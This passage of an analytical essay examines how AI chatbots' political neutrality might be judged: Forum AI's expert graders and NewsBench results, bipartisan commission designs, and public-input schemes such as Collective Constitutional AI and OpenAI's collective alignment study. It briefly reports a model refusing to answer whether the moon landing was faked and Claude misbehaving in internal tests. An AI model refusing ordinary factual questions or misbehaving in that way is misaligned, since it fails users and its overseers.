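Forum AI is a well-developed attempt to have independent experts judge the answers. Its founders are Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor who also ran Facebook's news division, and Robbie Goldfarb, another former Meta executive. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* lists experts including Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury secretary; Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former Speaker of the House; and Iván Duque Márquez, a former president of Colombia.

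The case for experts is strongest on technical subjects. Most people can tell whether an answer is coherent, but few know enough to judge whether an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations gives each side's best arguments. Hall, who advises Forum AI, adds in its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that AI companies lack this expertise too. He thinks a government can set ground rules but shouldn't rule on particular answers.

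The experts can't read millions of answers, so Forum AI builds automatic graders to imitate them. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the process. Staff gather the kinds of political questions people ask, interview experts about what a good answer would contain, and turn the interviews into written criteria. The experts then apply the criteria to real chatbot answers. If a criterion proves vague, or experts applying it in good faith disagree, the staff revise it and the experts try again. Once the verdicts are consistent, the staff calibrate the AI graders on them and on the experts' reasoning. The hardest cases go back to the bipartisan panel and Forum AI's leadership.

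Forum AI says the graders capture the "central tendency" of expert judgement. A central tendency loses information when experts are divided. If six experts would pass an answer and four would fail it, a grader that learns to pass it doesn't show that four of the ten disagreed.

NewsBench, which Forum AI launched in May 2026, covers 3,136 prompts and 12,542 answers from four chatbots. About 30% of the answers contained a factual error, and almost a quarter failed on neutrality:

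| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 9% | Left about 16 times as often as right |
| Gemini | 25% | Left about 5 times as often as right |
| Claude | 41% | Left about 13 times as often as right |
| Grok | 43% | Right about 4 times as often as left |

The most accurate chatbot also had the most lopsided failures, but the ratios don't show how many failures there were. A ratio of 16 to 1 could come from 16 left-leaning answers and one right-leaning one, or from 800 and 50.

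The headline result is even less informative about politics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so about 54% failed only on bias or sources. An answer can fail on sources by citing a Chinese state newspaper, even if the fact it cites is true.

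The graders agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. If that figure applies to neutrality, it is modest, because a grader that passed every answer would have agreed about three quarters of the time. Random mistakes would affect both sides equally, though, so they can't easily explain a ratio of 16 to 1. A grader that tended to rate neutral text as left-leaning could produce such a ratio, and Sakhawat and colleagues found that tendency in several models. The result for Grok makes it less likely that this tendency explains the whole ratio.

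Forum AI's independence depends partly on its funding. It raised $3 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Lerer Hippeau, with money from the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI company whose chatbot competes with the four in NewsBench but isn't among them. A buyer should know this, though it isn't evidence that Perplexity influenced the results. Forum AI relies on its experts' public reputations to keep them honest, since they would be embarrassed if caught yielding to pressure. This protects better against bribery than against partisanship, because a commentator can build a reputation on loyalty to one side.

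Forum AI also doubts the value of a "perfectly balanced nose count" of the parties, and looks for people who can fairly present views they reject. That is a sensible quality in a judge, but the company decides who has it. A socialist or a libertarian may not trust a panel of former officials and well-known commentators. The panel's influence could also grow, because Forum AI hopes its experts' judgements will help train models as well as grade them. If every developer used the same graders, one panel's habits of judgement would affect nearly every chatbot. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall himself warns against an expert "monoculture" about what counts as truth. Several competing panels would reduce that risk, especially if they published their criteria and sample verdicts.

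### Designing a bipartisan body

In a formally bipartisan body, the parties would choose the people who judge whether AI is politically neutral. No bill in Congress appears to propose such a body, but several would create commissions on related subjects, and their different designs are useful to compare.

The U.S. Senate's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026), a bill by Cruz and the Democrat Raphael Warnock, would create a 17-member commission to advise on the ethics of AI and other technologies. Each party's leaders in Congress would in effect choose six members, and the president would choose five. If the president chose five allies, one party would have 11 seats and the other six. Nine members make a quorum, so those 11 could meet and vote without anyone from the other party. Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, told States Newsroom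 that the commission could end up "fairly partisan" (*Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete*, 2026).

Other bills divide the seats differently. *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2023) describes a 20-member commission on which Democrats would fill half the seats. FedScoop reports that majority leaders in Congress would appoint six legislators to a proposed commission on AI and work, and minority leaders would appoint four. An even split forces the parties to cooperate but allows ties, most of which an uneven split would prevent by letting the majority win.

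Whoever designs the body also has to decide whether it can give orders. Cruz and Warnock's commission could only advise, and its members could publish dissents in its annual report. Advice with published dissents would probably suit disputes over values better than binding rulings, because a school choosing a chatbot could read both the majority's reasons and the minority's. An advisory body would also raise fewer constitutional problems, but companies could ignore advice they disliked.

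### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has binding powers to enforce the law on money in American elections. Its six seats are divided equally between Republicans and Democrats, and it needs four votes to act. Democrats blame this structure for gridlock, but some people prefer a regulator that can't act easily, as the title of Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023) indicates.

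The FEC has already struggled with AI. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) reports a 3–3 vote in June 2023 on whether to develop rules for fake AI-generated images in political advertising. The advocacy group Public Citizen filed another petition in July, and the commission took more than a year to decline it, as its Republican chairman recounts in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. If a board took that long to rule on a chatbot, the developer would often have replaced the model by then.

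One member changing sides can end a deadlock in a bipartisan body without any broad agreement. AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024) reports that by June 2024 three Republicans and one Democrat were voting together to loosen limits on political money.

Politicians can also disable such a body by leaving seats empty. Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, Republicans resigned, and on 1 May 2025 the FEC fell below the four members it needs. Since then it has been unable to investigate suspected violations, issue fines or write rules (NOTUS, *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*, 2026). Trump waited more than nine months to name anyone and then chose two Republicans. Padilla, Schumer and colleagues accused him of endangering the commission's independence by leaving out a Democrat (Office of Sen. Padilla, *Padilla,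 Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*). In July 2026, when Lawler and Gottheimer asked the FEC for help with AI and the midterms, it had two members (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day*, 2026).

The number of pending enforcement cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026). Ten Republican former commissioners still defend the design because it stops either party from controlling enforcement as long as enough seats are filled. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Senate planned to vote on the two nominees on 7 December. If it confirms them, the FEC will have exactly four members and still need four votes, so each commissioner will have a veto.

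If a tie left the developer's own rule in place, a deadlocked AI board would have no effect. But if a model needed the board's approval before going on sale, either party could keep it off the market. The board could avoid many ties by not voting on what counts as neutral. Instead, each party's members could write half the test questions, and the board could publish the model's results on each half.

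### Chilled speech and missing voices

Supporters of the Fairness Doctrine for American broadcasters argued that because there were few frequencies, the audience's right to hear diverse views should come before the broadcaster's freedom (Common Dreams (2021)). Regulators repealed the doctrine in 1987, partly because Americans by then had many more sources of news. Chatbots don't need scarce frequencies, although a few companies make most of the popular ones.

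Reason describes how partisans used "fairness" complaints against small stations that broadcast critics of the administration. The stations received hundreds of demands for free time to reply. A large network could afford to deal with them, but a small station had good reason to drop the programme. Campaigners could flood an AI board with complaints in the same way, and the smallest developers would suffer most. The Cato Institute expects both parties to use such rules for advantage, noting that Democrats and Republicans already want to attach opposite conditions to the law protecting online platforms. A board could limit the damage by testing random samples of answers instead of investigating every complaint.

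Balance between two parties also leaves other people out. The historian Michelle Hilmes, quoted in Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule*, describes an earlier broadcasting rule that obliged stations to restrict everyone outside the "broad mainstream". A separate equal-time law gave every candidate a right to airtime, so networks avoided debates that dozens of candidates could demand to join. In 1960, Congress temporarily suspended that right so that John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon could debate without the minor-party candidates.

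A bipartisan AI board would probably be least fair on questions where the two parties share an interest, such as whether a two-party system serves voters well. People in other countries use the same chatbots but would have no seat on the board. Both American parties accept that people may keep handguns at home, while Britain's main parties support a near-total ban. An answer halfway between the Republican and Democratic positions would therefore seem extreme to many British users.

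AI companies could also influence a board through the politicians who appoint it. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, reports that a group funded partly by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a 2026 House primary. A group that received $20 million from Anthropic spent money supporting him. Party leaders would know about such spending when they chose the board's members.

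### What a commission on AI risk could teach

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission of congressional committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public-interest groups and independent experts, which would deliver a first report within six months. Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, not political neutrality. One of the precedents she cites is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

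The mixed membership and the deadline would also suit a commission on neutrality. Developers could explain what a test can measure, and people from outside the industry could challenge the choice of test. But Baird's precedents concerned threats that both parties wanted to prevent, so members could argue mainly about how to prevent them. People who disagree about abortion don't share a goal in that way, and more expertise won't give them one. A six-month commission might well agree on which documents developers should publish and how outsiders should test a model, but it would be much less likely to agree on what a fair answer about abortion should contain. Its report would also soon be out of date unless somebody kept testing new models.

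## Asking the public: assemblies, surveys and rules for combining views

Politicians and experts on a commission have to guess what the people who use chatbots would accept. Developers can ask those people, and since 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all tried it by running surveys, having people rank answers, and bringing samples of citizens together to discuss AI. The people they ask disagree, so someone has to combine the replies into a standard, and the method they use can decide whose view wins.

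### Rules written by a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. They did this because, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a small number of developers were setting the values of AI models and the public had little say. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

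The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each participant had to vote on 30 before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements.

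Polis sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote. Here it found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the estimated share of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

They call this score "group-aware consensus". It is a form of bridging, because a statement that one group rejects gets a low score however much the other group likes it. The researchers added statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest-scoring statement they included had a score of 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% of each to agree with it to reach that score.

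About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and the needs of disabled people. One of the public's rules is that the model should be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". That rule can attract such wide support because it doesn't define objectivity, so people can vote for it whether they think objectivity means following the experts or treating both parties alike. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and concluded that people tended to agree about how chatbots should behave. But this agreement was about general principles. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and many political disputes begin with such conflicts.

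Huang and colleagues next trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

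Neither model leaned further left or right than the other on a test that compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. But the model with the public's constitution resembled every political group less, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. So people's views on political issues are a poor guide to how they want a chatbot to discuss those issues. A developer who trained a model to copy Americans' opinions on abortion would be ignoring what the Americans who contributed to this constitution asked for.

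The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. The company added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, citing this research. It has since replaced that constitution with a much longer one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers.

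### How the combining rule picks the winner

Suppose 1,000 people vote on how a chatbot should handle policy questions, and they fall into groups of 700 and 300. Statement X is that the chatbot should say which policy is best. Statement Y is that it should set out the main positions with the evidence for each.

| Statement | Support in the group of 700 | Support in the group of 300 | Total support | Multiplied group support |
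|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% (630 people) | 20% (60 people) | 69.0% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Y | 66% (462 people) | 64% (192 people) | 65.4% | 0.66 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42 |

X wins if the developer adds up all supporters, but Y wins if the developer multiplies support across the groups. Someone who prefers totals can point out that 36 more people support X. Someone who prefers bridging can answer that 240 of the 300 people in the smaller group don't support X but will have to use the same chatbot. The votes can't settle this disagreement because it is about how to weight them.

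Neither statement comes close to 0.723, so neither would have got into the public's constitution. A high threshold keeps out rules that one side dislikes, but it also leaves the most disputed questions out of the constitution, and the developer then decides them.

Unlike maximum equal approval, multiplying the groups' support rates doesn't require them to be equal. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 50% of the other would score 0.475 and beat Y, despite the 45-point gap. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. With 85% support in every group, a statement scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five, so a threshold chosen for two groups would be far too strict for five.

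The groups also may not match political parties. Polis groups people who vote alike on statements about AI, and they may have little else in common. If Republicans made up 30% of a sample and were spread evenly across both groups, half of them could reject a statement that still had 85% support in each group. A developer who wants to call a model politically neutral should therefore also check support by party.

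Chance also played a part, because the 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. If 85% of that group really agreed with a statement, a sample of 50 votes could easily have produced a figure of 80% or 90%, enough to move a borderline statement across the threshold.

### When majorities go round in a circle

With three options, a majority may not even have a consistent preference. Suppose a developer asks three equally large groups whether a chatbot should decline to discuss abortion, give a balanced account, or state a conclusion:

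| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decline | Balance | Conclude |
| 2 | Balance | Conclude | Decline |
| 3 | Conclude | Decline | Balance |

The third group most wants the chatbot to give a conclusion, and would rather it declined to answer than gave a balanced answer, which the group considers waffle. Two of the three groups prefer declining to balance, two prefer balance to a conclusion, and two prefer a conclusion to declining. Whichever option the developer adopts, two thirds of the people would prefer the same alternative.

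Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If people first vote between declining and balance, declining wins and then loses to stating a conclusion. If they first vote between declining and a conclusion, the conclusion wins and then loses to balance.

Ordinary post-training hides this problem. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and no set of single scores can put the first answer above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. The standard reward model, fitted to these votes, gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, when people actually split two to one. The language model's choice between the answers then depends on tendencies it already had, although the developer could truthfully say it had trained the model on everyone's ratings.

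The study of such rules is called social choice theory. In its most famous result, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can always meet three modest-sounding requirements. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person may always get their way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work on language models, including proofs that alignment methods violate desirable properties under certain conditions.

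Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory to decide which people to ask, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine and use it. That is better than giving up on public input, which is itself a rule that gives votes only to the developer's staff. But no rule is best in every respect, so a developer should announce its rule before seeing the votes. Otherwise it can try several and keep the one whose result it likes.

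### Asking people to judge answers

People may find it easier to choose between several answers than to write general rules. In 2023 OpenAI invited teams to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, saying, "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions." Its sample questions included when a model should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. OpenAI gave $100,000 grants to 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

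Rappler reports that 85% of one team's participants supported a clause saying only that a policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise and AI's capabilities change. Like the public's rule about objectivity, the clause was popular partly because it left so much undecided. OpenAI said it planned to use what it had learned to design systems for public input.

OpenAI's own study, *Collective alignment* (2025), followed in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read, and compared the two rankings. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but less often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

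The 80% figure doesn't mean that four people in five approve of the Spec, because it depends on how GPT-5 interprets vague rules. OpenAI admits that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. The figure is also an average that includes subjects on which most people agree, and agreement was lower on some subjects, including political content, which matters most here.

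OpenAI adopted some of the changes the disagreements suggested, deferred others and set others aside. It expected to accept fewer changes to the rules with the most authority. Its stated reason was that participants judged one prompt at a time, so they had no cause to consider what would happen if thousands of campaigns used the same permission to target voters. That is a fair point, but OpenAI could have put it to the participants and asked again. It didn't show them the final proposals.

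Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, went back to the same study to find out why people preferred some answers. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They score an answer by adding up the criteria it meets, and each criterion counts for

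$$\text{average rating} \times n^{1/4},$$

where $n$ is the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average counts for 10, while one that a single person rates at 8 counts for 8. If the researchers had simply added up the ratings, the first would have counted for ten times as much as the second. The fourth root thus gives one person with strong feelings a good deal of influence, and nothing in the data requires that choice. Hitzig and colleagues write that there is no single correct way to combine preferences.

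They also made a shorter list for each prompt by keeping up to four highly rated criteria that were meant to be compatible. When the question was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average wanted an answer that gave both sides and didn't want a clear, one-sided stance. Under the short list, the model should therefore give thorough pros and cons. When a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the model should, under the short list, avoid personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would welcome that affirmation, but a conservative Christian parent would reasonably call it a political lean, and it came from the participants rather than a company's staff.

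Other researchers have collected preferences for anyone to use. For the PRISM dataset, released in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can test whether a model that pleases the average rater annoys a particular group. In 2025, researchers at Meta released Community Alignment, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. They found that models' answers to the same prompt were often too similar to reveal how people's preferences differed. If all four answers support the same view, a rater who holds another view can only choose the best-written one. The researchers therefore prompted the model to produce answers that reflected different values. Both datasets make it easier for developers to take account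 of disagreement, but no developer has to use them.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer who has collected conflicting views doesn't always have to choose one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a model can reflect several views. Suppose 50% of a city's residents want a cap on rents, 30% oppose it and 20% are unsure.

| Kind | What the model does | Example |
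|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Gives all the reasonable views in its answer | Every resident who asks gets the case for a cap, the case against it and the reasons for doubt |
| Steerable pluralism | Takes a particular perspective when steered towards it | A resident who asks for a free-market view gets one |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives answers in the same proportions as a population | Of 100 residents who ask, about 50 get support for a cap, 30 get opposition and 20 get uncertainty |

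The first kind takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. It suits someone who wants to understand a dispute. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary training may already produce some of it, because longer answers typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to include these perspectives directly. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers.

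Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and a society's opinion on that can be badly wrong. In 1800, most countries would not have considered votes for women a reasonable idea, so a model that strictly followed public opinion would have left out a view that later became widely accepted. A model should at least mention a serious argument from outside the accepted range when a user asks for one.

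Steerable pluralism leaves more of the choice of perspective to the user, but the model still needs a default for people who don't state one. If it infers a perspective from a user's name or location, it will guess wrong for many people.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but makes less sense for advice, because each resident hears only one view, picked by chance. Researchers test it by comparing a model's answers with real survey results. The test counts refusals against a model, which is why the model trained on the public's constitution did worse on it.

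### Giving people time to think

Most people have never considered how a chatbot should discuss abortion, so a quick survey may record only a first reaction. In a deliberative forum, participants receive balanced information, question experts and discuss the subject in small groups before giving their views. Meta used this method with 1,545 participants in a forum on generative AI, according to CDDRL's *Science and Technology*.

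In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and civil-society groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if the agent needed approval before finalising an action. They wanted agents to adapt to their culture, preferably by asking about their norms instead of assuming them. That preference supports steerable pluralism if users do the steering. The forum wasn't about political neutrality, so it doesn't show whether people would be equally comfortable with agents adapting to their politics.

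Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings but doesn't name any product the company changed as a result. The Stanford lab has planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

Governments have tried smaller, longer meetings. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each, far more than anyone needs to cast 30 votes on Polis. Such depth limits how many people can take part. If organisers picked 40 people purely at random, there would be about a 13% chance that a group making up 5% of the county had no member in the room. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to bring community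 assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance.

Anthropic's recent efforts are less like votes. In March 2026 it published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI, which Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* calls the largest qualitative study of its kind. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution. One session led Anthropic to test a tool that Claude could call for a reminder of its ethical commitments. With it, Claude misbehaved less often in several internal tests. Conversations like these can produce ideas that a survey wouldn't, but Anthropic chose the participants, so they can't claim to represent anyone else.

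### Who frames the questions, and for which public

Critics can fairly say that the organisers of these projects shape the answers before anyone votes. Huang and colleagues wrote the first statements and decided which later ones were irrelevant. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because a chatbot at that time couldn't do so. OpenAI chose the prompts that people judged. A company could also avoid an awkward subject by not asking about it.

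Participants can correct some of this, because they write most of the statements on Polis. Huang and colleagues doubt that their 21 opening statements made much difference to the final pool of 275. They published the anonymised votes and the code, so critics can apply another rule for combining votes to the same data. A stronger check would be to run the process twice, once with opening statements written by conservatives and once with statements written by progressives, and see whether the same statements win.

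The choice of participants is harder to fix. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, points out that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that researchers don't know how this affects who takes part. Surveying users instead reaches people with different views. In polling Dai reports, Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A study of 81,000 Claude users is therefore good evidence of what Claude users think, but surveying more of them wouldn't show what Americans think. Letting anyone join would allow organised campaigns to flood the process, a problem that random selection largely prevents.

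Choosing whose views to count is also difficult when users live in different countries. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's study lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. One CoVal prompt concerned the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The short list of criteria required the model to mention effects on gender equality, although some participants wanted it to omit moral commentary unless the user asked for it. It isn't obvious why a worldwide sample should decide this for a Senegalese user, or why a Senegalese majority should decide it for a Senegalese woman who objects to polygyny.

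A developer could run a separate process in each country and set different defaults based on the results. OpenAI mentions multiple defaults as a possible future step. This respects local opinion on questions of value, such as how strictly to regulate guns. It works badly where a government punishes dissent, because people there may not give honest answers. It also works badly for questions of fact, because the correct answers are the same in every country.

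### Minorities and mistakes

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution involves "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly right, because under the multiplied score a large group can't impose a rule on another group that rejects it. But the score protects only minorities that are big and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group. If 35 of the 700 people in the larger group belong to a small religion, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.95.

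Progressives may worry about what a majority would have a model say about transgender people, and conservatives about what it would say about traditional religion. National constitutions deal with this by putting some rights beyond an ordinary vote, and a developer can do the same. It might let the public decide how much a model volunteers its opinions, but not whether it helps members of an unpopular faith as well as others. The developer or a court then has to choose which rights to protect, so the public no longer decides everything. Majorities don't always neglect minorities, though. Americans asked for rules about disability that Anthropic's own constitution lacked, and the model trained on those rules showed a comparatively large fall in bias against disabled people.

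A majority can also be wrong about facts, such as whether a vaccine causes autism. People who favour public input can reply that the public should vote on how a model behaves, while evidence should settle the facts. The moon-landing example suggests that ordinary people can choose sensible rules for handling facts, since a constitution that stressed objectivity was associated with a more factual answer.

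Someone must still decide which questions count as settled. The public could approve a general rule, such as stating a conclusion when nearly all relevant researchers agree, and leave experts to apply it. There is some support for mixing roles this way. Rappler reports that people found a policy more trustworthy when the process combined AI with other steps, such as experts curating the clauses or a final democratic vote.

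### Whether anyone has to listen

In each of these projects, the company kept the final decision. OpenAI reviewed the public's proposals internally, and Anthropic took one principle from its experiment into Claude 3. A sceptic could conclude that companies get credit for consulting the public while staying free to ignore it. Public bodies aren't necessarily better. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, draws on nearly two decades of work with local governments and says that they reliably collect residents' views but are then disinclined to act on them.

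Companies have some reason to keep a veto. A thousand people judging individual answers may approve a rule that would be dangerous at scale, and a company is responsible for what its product does. But a company could keep its veto and still make stricter commitments than any of these companies did. Before a vote, it could list the decisions the public will control, the rule for combining votes and the grounds on which it may reject a result. Afterwards, it could publish a reason for each rejection and let the participants respond.

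*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that some decisions are too grave to depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive. Whether a military should use AI to identify bombing targets, for example, is a question for "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics". This argument is persuasive for weapons but less so for chatbots' political answers. A legislature that forced every chatbot to follow a standard approved by the majority would raise the same free-speech objections as any other government standard, because free-speech protections exist largely for people whom the majority dislikes.

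A company can bind itself without such a law by advertising that the public sets its model's political rules. That is a specific promise, and outsiders can check it against the published votes to see whether the company has quietly overridden them. Enforcing that promise under ordinary consumer-protection law would be much easier to justify than deciding whether a model is neutral.
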